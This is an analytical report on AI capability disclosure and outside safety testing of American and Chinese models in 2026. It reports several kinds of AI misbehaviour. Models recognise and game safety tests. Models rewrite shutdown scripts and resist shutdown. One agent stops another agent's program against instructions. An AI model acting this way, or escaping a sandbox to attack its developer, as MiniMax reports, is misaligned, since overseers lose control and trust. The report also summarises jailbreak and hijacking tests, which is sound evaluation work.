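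If Neo Research's estimate was right, a Chinese model should have matched Mythos Preview in cyber ability between roughly July and October. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not done so in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, far below the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for the gap, and Kimi K3's makers could not have distilled a model they had no access to. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym in August but trailed it in other cyber tests. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially maxed out, which makes it a poor test of whether anyone has caught up.

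Percentage estimates are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are, because an average that includes more easy tests will show a smaller gap even if neither model has changed. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was less than one percentage point behind Mythos Preview on a set of high-school mathematics problems but nearly 36 points behind on ExploitBench.

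Score gaps are also hard to convert into months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index, or four months. But it puts the frontier's longer-term rate of improvement at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both calculations are reasonable, and the frontier may simply have moved faster in 2026. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that uneven release dates also matter. If a Chinese model released in June scores between an American model from February and a stronger one from April, it is four months behind the first or two months behind the second.

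Even a perfect estimate of the lag couldn't isolate the effect of disclosure. The lag depends on how fast both sides move, so a Chinese developer could speed up because of a system card and still fall further behind if American developers sped up more. Chinese progress also depended on chips, money, distillation and the developers' own research, all of which changed during 2026. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories in November.

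Withheld models also make the American frontier harder to measure. Mythos Preview counts from February 24 if the measure includes models that only a company's own staff can use, from April if it includes restricted models, and not at all if it includes only public releases. China's frontier is uncertain for the same reason. The security expert Alex Stamos told Axios that developers there might have very good models that they haven't released.

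A better test would compare cyber ability with fields that the April disclosures covered less. If the disclosures drew Chinese developers towards hacking, their cyber scores should have risen faster than their other scores. In a rough comparison using CAISI's figures, V4 Pro solved about 32% of the hacking exercises in April, and GLM-5.2 solved 39% in June. On a private test of translating programs from one language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. Cyber ability rose while this other programming skill did not, as expected if the disclosures had an effect. But the models come from companies with different strengths, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the exercises, and GLM-5.2 was probably trained in large part before April. The same comparison across several models from one developer would be more convincing, especially with evidence of when that developer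 decided to train for cyber tasks.

The timing so far doesn't show that Chinese developers caught up faster because of the Mythos disclosures, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain of a month or two.

### Publishing a measure of general progress

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, from which competitors could learn more about how to keep up. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability p, the loss for that piece is −ln(p), and the developer averages this over a long document. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it 80% has 1.25.

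OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the loss it measured on its own code. The evaluation group METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

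OpenAI's record of how well its underlying models predicted private code at each point over several years is more sensitive than most of what Anthropic published about Mythos. A rival could discover GPT-5.5's hacking ability by using it, but couldn't obtain this record by using a finished product. The record also concerns general capability, where a small advantage can improve a developer's models at almost everything. Anthropic's card showed that progress was accelerating but didn't identify the kind of research responsible. Competitors could learn from OpenAI's record that large gains were available in pretraining, which could influence how they allocate their computing power.

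The record didn't show Chinese developers how to achieve the gains it reported. They also can't run their own models on OpenAI's private code, so they can't use the record to measure exactly how far behind they are. In both respects it resembles the performance charts for o1. It would be almost useless to criminals.

On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this with perplexity, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such an agreement would require a number that companies can compare, and a company that keeps its own figures secret can't easily ask others to reveal theirs.

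Anthropic followed on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. However, he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. If he is right, rivals would learn less about Anthropic's and OpenAI's strength from these records than it seems, and the records would also be less useful for enforcing a limit.

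One American company responded to another within two weeks, which is quick for such a sensitive disclosure. Pacing development internationally would require Chinese developers to publish comparable figures too.

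## Kimi K3 and GLM-5: Chinese models tested by outsiders

When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, an American laboratory or agency can run the model on its own computers and measure some of its properties, even if the company publishes nothing about them. Chinese developers could not do the same with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. So even if rivals publish nothing comparable, as the third premise of the case against disclosure holds, that may matter less than it seems.

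Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, all released in the summer of 2026, show how much outsiders can find out about a model by testing it. The two GLM models are later versions of GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February.

### What came with each release

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | June 16 | July 16 | August 14 |
| Open weights | At launch | July 27 | Planned for two weeks after launch |
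| Developer's own cyber results | None | None in the launch post or model card | Three benchmarks |
| Developer's own safeguard results | None | None in the launch post or model card | None in the model card |

Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a coding model with ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's testing center, found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that no developer could have trained on. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads.

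Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the 2.8-trillion-parameter model's scores on dozens of benchmarks, none of which measures help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The closest thing to a safety finding is a warning about "excessive proactiveness", which means that K3 may make decisions the user didn't expect when instructions are unclear. Moonshot advises customers to set explicit limits but doesn't say how often this happens.

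Moonshot's in-house coding test includes some cybersecurity tasks, and the model card, copied in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, reports how often American models declined them but gives no such figure for K3. Out of 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a weaker model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filter stopped 10. A customer might well conclude from this comparison that American safeguards are a handicap.

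Moonshot also published a detailed technical report alongside the weights, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Any safety results in the report would have come out 11 days after the public gained access to the model.

Z.ai published considerably more with its next model. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes these cyber results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
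|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

Z.ai also explained how it ran the tests, including the time limits, the number of attempts and the restrictions on internet access that stopped the model from looking up answers. This is about as much detail on methods as an American card would give. (The software Z.ai put around its model for these tests was Anthropic's Claude Code.)

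The card is less clear about where the ability came from. Z.ai calls it "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up the later stages of training. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, using cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both can be true, but how much of the ability came from the cyber training matters to other developers, who would like to know whether ordinary coding training is enough to produce a model that is good at hacking.

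Z.ai delayed releasing the weights to allow two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The card contains no findings from that evaluation and no results on biology or refusals.

### How outsiders tested the models

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. It checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Because CAISI never sent a question to Z.ai's service, Z.ai could not see the tests, filter the answers or substitute a different model.

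CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))). CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves half of the tasks at some level of difficulty would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points.

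The safeguard tests produced mixed results:

- **Malicious questions.** CAISI put 30 openly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way.
- **Exploit development.** On ten tasks that asked the model to build exploits step by step, without any stated malice, it never refused.
- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than the American ones.
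- **Hijacking.** None of 31 public attacks succeeded. Attacks that an automated system developed for each model did better, though GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more of them than other open models.

An American company would hardly have learned more about GLM-5.2's refusals from a system card than from CAISI's tests. But CAISI tested only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model, and anyone with the weights can remove those. CAISI could have removed them too, to measure what a determined attacker would get, but it chose not to, so its results are a lower bound on what a malicious user could do.

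Graphistry and Semgrep, two software companies, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI, whose tests gave more weight to exploiting flaws, found GLM-5.2 well behind the best American models. The two findings are compatible, since Epoch AI had found that models differ less in finding flaws than in exploiting them. But a reader who saw only one of these evaluations could misjudge the model.

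CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, so they had to use a hosted version. Because of how it was hosted, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to attack 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

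The other main test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which an expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over.

| Model | Average progress (32 steps) | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Step 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | Step 17 | 1 |
| Best American models | Step 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

The institutes concluded from K3's one success that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. Moonshot's launch post described how K3 could edit video and design a chip, but readers did not learn about its ability to attack networks until two governments reported it a week later.

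### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model knows it is being tested. Neo Research, the safety laboratory in Singapore, gave several models a version of an Anthropic test that places them in fictional situations where something threatens their goals or continued operation. The Next Web reports these scores for evaluation awareness, meaning how often a model recognised the test:

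| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the Chinese models had risen from near zero within a few months. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told Chow that a developer's own tests might then not reflect how the model behaves once people use it.

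This problem weakens American system cards at least as much as outside tests of Chinese models, since Claude had the highest score. A model that suspects a test can easily behave well in a story about blackmail, but it can't fake an exploit that works. It could, however, fail on purpose, which would make CAISI's capability results too low.

K3 may be worse in this respect than its predecessor. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that K3 referred to the evaluation set-up in about 61% of test runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. Much of its reasoning was about what the grader would reward, sometimes when there was no grader. This suggests K3's benchmark scores may overstate how useful it is in ordinary work. LatchBio could see the problem because K3 shows its reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users.

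### A proposal for assessments within 72 hours

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) found that independent evaluations of Chinese models were scarce, even though outsiders can test open models. Remler compared American and Chinese models on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises. Many of the American scores came from developers' own model cards, while the Chinese scores came from outside evaluators. There were no scores for GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 or two other recent Chinese models, although GLM-5's weights had been public for about four months.

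The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, had by then published three assessments of Chinese models. Each appeared weeks or months after the model's release, and after CAISI had finished the technical work. Remler proposes that the department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 took 22 days, and the joint assessment of K3 took seven. How much a faster assessment would help depends on how the developer releases the model. A 72-hour deadline for K3 would have fallen eight days before the weights came out, giving software companies time to prepare. The same deadline for GLM-5.2 would have fallen after anyone who wanted the model already had it.

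Testing quickly also makes the results less precise. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone, and its margin of error is larger than for the other models. A three-day assessment of an unfamiliar model would probably be even rougher. It could still show whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing, which Remler thinks is the most important question, however far the model is from the American frontier. For K3, ten attempts on one simulated network were enough to show this.

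### American interests and Chinese replies

The American evaluators are not neutral. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, and it announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by reporting that the models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, although adoption has little to do with safety. Remler wants to preserve the American lead and argues that the most effective policies would reduce China's overall capacity to develop and use AI. Companies also test their competitors' models. Anthropic (2026) included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in its simulations of models acting against their users' interests.

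Some of these interests conflict, since an agency promoting American exports would like Chinese models to look weak, while an advocate of tighter controls would like them to look dangerous. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also includes findings favorable to Z.ai, such as that the model was probably the most capable open model at its release.

The best protection against bias is that others can repeat the tests. ExploitBench and the weights of GLM-5.2 and K3 are public. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% in the government assessment, and Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 has the same number. Z.ai either got the same result or trusted the governments' result enough to print it. But nobody outside CAISI can repeat its private tests of safeguards and hijacking.

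Small differences between scores deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, a bigger change than expected from the stated margin of error.

Moonshot doesn't dispute the overall ranking, and wrote in its launch post that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Chinese companies' main reply to the security worries is that defenders need open models. Z.ai wrote that the world "must also have an open shield", and at least one good example supports this argument. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails on American models blocked its requests.

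Irene Zhang notes in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that Chinese documents regularly include the accusation that the United States is turning AI into a geopolitical and security issue. Her colleague Lily Ottinger gives a more practical explanation for the lack of safety testing. She gathered from talking to Chinese researchers that they make their models exactly as safe as the law requires because they are short of computing power. If so, the example of American system cards will have limited influence on them until testing takes less computing power or the law changes.

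### What the weights cannot show

| Kind of content | What Z.ai and Moonshot published | What outsiders measured | What outsiders cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Coding scores, and cyber scores for GLM-5.3 | Exploits, network attacks, programming | Results from before release, and anything about unreleased models |
| Test methods | Settings for each benchmark | They used their own methods | How hard the developer tried to draw out dangerous abilities |
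| Safeguards | Very little | Refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking | What the developer filtered out of the training data |
| Decision rules | A two-week delay for GLM-5.3 | Nothing | The result that would have stopped the release |

The last column covers much of what a good system card should disclose. Z.ai presumably learned something from its two weeks of tests with security partners, but outsiders can't tell whether it changed the model as a result or would have withheld the weights if the partners had objected. Details about training data are just as hard for outsiders to find. NVIDIA, which offers K3 to its own customers, lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed.

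Developers also use models internally before anyone else can test them. Moonshot disclosed that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the small programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Outsiders couldn't have learned this from the weights. It is a sign that AI was speeding up Moonshot's own research, which was also the subject of a revealing part of Anthropic's Mythos card.

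American competitors can get far more from these releases than the safety results suggest. Moonshot described two changes to K3's design, released software it had used for training, and estimated that its new design and training methods together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. Competitors can study all of this and run the finished model.

As with DeepSeek's R1, the third premise is mostly right about published safety results and wrong about useful technical information. Defenders lose most from the Chinese companies' silence because they have to wait for somebody else's tests. The first outside results for GLM-5.2 came within nine days of its release and CAISI's report came after three weeks, but attackers could download the model immediately.

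### If Chinese developers closed their best models

This conclusion depends on the Chinese companies continuing to release their strongest models, and Moonshot has already tried to limit the hacking ability of one model. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, with weights to follow by November 4. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills. The company wrote that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

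Outsiders could check part of that. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had stronger models by then, so Moonshot seems to have kept its word about the frontier. But even with less cyber training, K3.1 Pro matched the best closed model of June, and its users can remove any safeguards it has. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much the curbs achieved, because they would have to compare the model with a version trained on the full data.

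Moonshot could also keep a stronger version for itself, and the Chinese government might even want it to. In October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws. Zhang describes a scenario in which the state uses a powerful model first and lets the company release only a weakened version. Three of her colleagues at ChinaTalk each gave this scenario a 15% chance.

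If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights but still sold access, American testers could still learn a fair amount, as they did from the hosted version of K3. They would have to work through the company's filters, and the company could watch their tests. If the best models stayed inside the companies or the government, tests of the public ones would make China look further behind than it was. American developers would then know less about the strongest Chinese models than Chinese developers knew about Mythos Preview in April, because Chinese developers had its 245-page system card.

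## DeepSeek's external assessment and risk policy of late 2026

Outsiders who test a Chinese model's weights can't learn how the developer judged its dangers or what would have stopped the release. In late 2026 DeepSeek began to disclose some of this. It paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test one of its models, and Concordia published the results on November 26. On December 3, DeepSeek published its rules for deciding which of its models people may download.

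Both documents resemble what American developers publish, so they are a good test of the claim that disclosure norms spread. But the resemblance alone doesn't show that DeepSeek was following the American example, because Chinese companies had made similar promises two years earlier and several other pressures on them had grown since.

### What Chinese companies had already promised

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies that signed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, agreed to identify capabilities that would be too dangerous and to plan what they would do if a model reached them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers also approached Chinese companies. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the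 only Chinese developer to sign.

That December, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, announced them. Like the Seoul text, they commit the signatories to red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its dangers), openness about what models can and can't do, and an internal organization responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones directly.

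The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But it leaves out the main feature of the Seoul commitments, the red lines that a model must not cross. Singer suggests that the government wanted to avoid looking restrictive while it was counting on AI for economic growth.

Singer also writes that China often launches its own version of an international idea shortly before joining the international effort, because policies with Chinese roots have more legitimacy at home. In 2023, for example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risks. A Chinese safety document that cites no foreign source may therefore still be based on foreign work.

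DeepSeek partly kept its promise to look for dangers, but did much less to tell the public about them. A year after the December 2024 commitments, the American Security Project found no Chinese company publishing detailed information on novel risks. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation. Its scope and timing remained unknown. DeepSeek also published a document that described how it filters training data and warned of hallucination and abuse, according to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*.

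In July 2025, two Chinese organizations, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which supplied the missing red lines. Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and a developer whose model crosses a red line should suspend its development or deployment.

The laboratory published its own tests of leading models the same month. None of the models crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. So a Chinese institution was publishing dangerous-capability results more than a year before DeepSeek commissioned any for publication. The framework has since reached version 2.0.

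### Concordia's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its April predecessor, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers five areas:

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
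| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but falls short of the strongest models on hard reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Is worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, and more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, though still less reluctant than the other models |
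| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods |

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. An American company that read only this would learn that DeepSeek was behind. In the race models, news of a wide gap usually gives neither side a reason to cut safety work.

The results on safeguards are less reassuring. In tests where the model could avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script 40% of the time without added guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Concordia AI's adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts the attack to the model's responses, lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology. Concordia therefore warns that a less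 capable model isn't necessarily less risky to deploy, especially with open weights.

Concordia used the model through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to a model without access to its weights. It could therefore test the model without the added guardrails but presumably couldn't retrain it to stop refusing, so its misuse results, like CAISI's for GLM-5.2, are probably a lower bound.

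The shutdown figure is also uncertain because, according to Concordia, the model often recognised well-known tests of shutdown resistance and misaligned behaviour as tests. Concordia advises caution in interpreting those results. The model also sometimes looked up answers or exploited gaps in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which could make it seem more capable than it is.

#### How independent the assessment was

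DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the findings, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. These terms compare well with American practice, where independent reviews of safety evaluations are rare.

The terms don't remove every conflict of interest. DeepSeek still decides whom to hire next time, and Concordia sells advice on AI safety. Concordia also co-wrote the framework that DeepSeek's policy cites, so it benefits when DeepSeek takes that framework seriously. However, Concordia published the shutdown result even though it made for bad publicity.

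The assessment's biggest weakness as disclosure is its timing. If the number in the model's name is its release date, August 13, the results came 105 days after release, two and a half times the median delay among the late results in SemiAnalysis's count. That was too late to help anyone deciding in August whether to install V4 Pro, and by November DeepSeek had already released a newer model, V4.1 Flash.

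#### The separate tests reported in October

On October 28, Reuters reported tests of this newer model by a different group, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organization whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun AI ran the tests without help from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters story.

| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
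| Delay after release | 11 days or less | About 105 days |
| Funding from DeepSeek | None | Paid for the assessment |
| Scope | 34 tests of how the model behaves as an agent | Dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards in five areas |
| Resisted shutdown | 39% after a warning that shutdown was imminent | 40% without guardrails |
| Resisted shutdown, with a countermeasure | 2% when told to allow it | 12% with guardrails |

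The 39% and 40% look like confirmation of each other, but they come from different models in different tests, and both models often seemed to know that they were being tested. The countermeasures differ more usefully. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can add an instruction to permit shutdown, at no cost, whereas DeepSeek's guardrails stay on DeepSeek's servers. (A malicious user can leave the instruction out, of course.)

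Fangcun also found that the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. DeepSeek had not responded to a request for comment when the story appeared. V4.1 Flash was by then the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

Fangcun was much faster than Concordia and had no obligations to DeepSeek, but it tested how agents behave, while Concordia measured how much help the models gave with biological and chemical weapons. Both groups are Chinese, which weakens the idea that only American agencies with an interest in the result publicly scrutinise DeepSeek's models.

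### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

DeepSeek's policy, published on December 3, is a 12-page summary of what the company calls an internal framework. According to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, the policy opens by acknowledging a growing body of research suggesting that the most advanced models may already have the potential to cause "systemic" harm. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

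DeepSeek offers its models both through its own website and API and as downloadable weights. Each kind of release now needs its own approval, so DeepSeek may offer a model on its website but judge its weights too dangerous to release. Before it releases any weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas without the guardrails.

The company then places the model in one of three tiers, separately for each risk. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each tier requires:

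| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

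A model that is mediocre overall can still be in L3 for one risk, as a chemistry model might be. Assigning levels by risk is more sensible than using an overall ranking, which could hide a dangerous speciality.

The evaluations measure a model's abilities, its inclinations and how well the countermeasures work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Inclinations matter because a model that can deceive people is a different problem from one that also tends to, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

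An AI ethics committee of at least seven people oversees all this. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that its members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy also separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release. But the committee consists mainly of employees, some from teams that presumably want the model released. 刘 doubts that any company's voluntary commitments will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

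#### What the public will see

DeepSeek promises that future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. This would give outsiders some of the information they can't get from the weights. But DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. It also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so outsiders would find it hard to prove that it had put a model in the wrong tier.

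DeepSeek's tiers depend on a model's ability, so they don't account for how well it resists jailbreaks. V4 Pro 0813 had weak resistance, but it would have been L1 in every area because it was below the strongest open model in each, by Concordia's comparison. It would still have had to pass DeepSeek's ordinary safety assessment, but would not have needed the red-line analysis and committee approval required for L2 and L3 models.

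### How American results could affect the tiers

The boundaries of DeepSeek's tiers shift as the best models improve. The strongest open model marks the top of L1, and the leading closed models mark the bottom of L3. In late 2026 the best closed models are American, so American companies in effect determine when DeepSeek's strictest rule applies.

For example, Z.ai reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on known flaws. If DeepSeek had used only this test and these two models, a new model scoring 50% would have been L1, one scoring 60% L2, and one scoring 80% L3.

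DeepSeek could test the American models itself through their APIs, but the APIs' filters block many dangerous requests. Suppose the filters blocked enough tasks to lower Fable 5's measured score to 58%. The new model that scored 60% would then move from L2 to L3. American system cards often report tests of models without such filters, or of versions not trained to refuse. DeepSeek could get a more accurate reference point from those cards, which in this example would make the new model easier to release.

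Comparing its model with American ones gives DeepSeek a use for American disclosure other than copying methods or catching up. The comparison could be harmless if it is accurate and stops DeepSeek from overestimating the danger of its own model. But a high score for an American model is a poor reason to think that a slightly weaker model is safe to release, because the American company keeps its model behind guardrails, while DeepSeek's users would have the weights.

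*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* describes the upper reference point as leading closed models available through an API, while 刘 describes it as frontier models available through controlled channels. Under 刘's broader description, DeepSeek might include a model that only selected American partners can use, such as Claude Mythos Preview. DeepSeek couldn't test such a model, so it would have to rely on whatever the American developer had published.

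The boundaries also move over time. If Moonshot releases a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 the day before becomes L1, although it is no less dangerous. This is defensible, since a second model adds little risk if people can already download one that is just as capable. But if every Chinese developer uses the same argument, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and the best open models can approach the American frontier in many small steps.

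Moonshot's K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK's network tests. Once K3.1 Pro's weights are public, a new DeepSeek model just below that level would be rated L1 for cyberattacks, even though in April Anthropic judged an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release.

The red-line analysis should limit this drift, because a red line describes an unacceptable outcome regardless of what competitors have done. DeepSeek's policy takes its red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. But the analysis applies only to L2 and L3, so a model can be exempt if a stronger open model already exists. Some American companies also consider their competitors before deciding whether to pause, but DeepSeek makes the comparison earlier, when it decides how closely to examine the model.

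### MiniMax's M4 and measures by other companies

MiniMax released its flagship model M4 on December 3, the same day as DeepSeek's policy, according to 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命*. Five days later, Ma reported in the state-run *Global Times* that MiniMax had restricted some abilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China.

MiniMax gave alarming reasons for the restrictions. It said that during testing and reinforcement learning the model had:

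- broken modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks
- found and repaired many unknown, serious flaws in widely used open-source software
- combined flaws to escape from a sandbox, gain greater control of outside computers and attack MiniMax's own systems

The company strengthened its defences in response to the attacks on its own systems. Few American system cards contain an admission this embarrassing, and a company that wanted only good publicity might have left it out.

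Ma attributes the encryption results to M4, but CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes them to MIM, a separate model that only MiniMax and vetted researchers can use. If CoinLab is right, outside tests of M4 will underestimate what MiniMax can do.

MiniMax's announcement resembles Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, but access is narrower and there is less evidence, at least as Ma reports it. Ma does not name an encryption scheme or give success rates, and only Chinese institutions are to get the restricted abilities.

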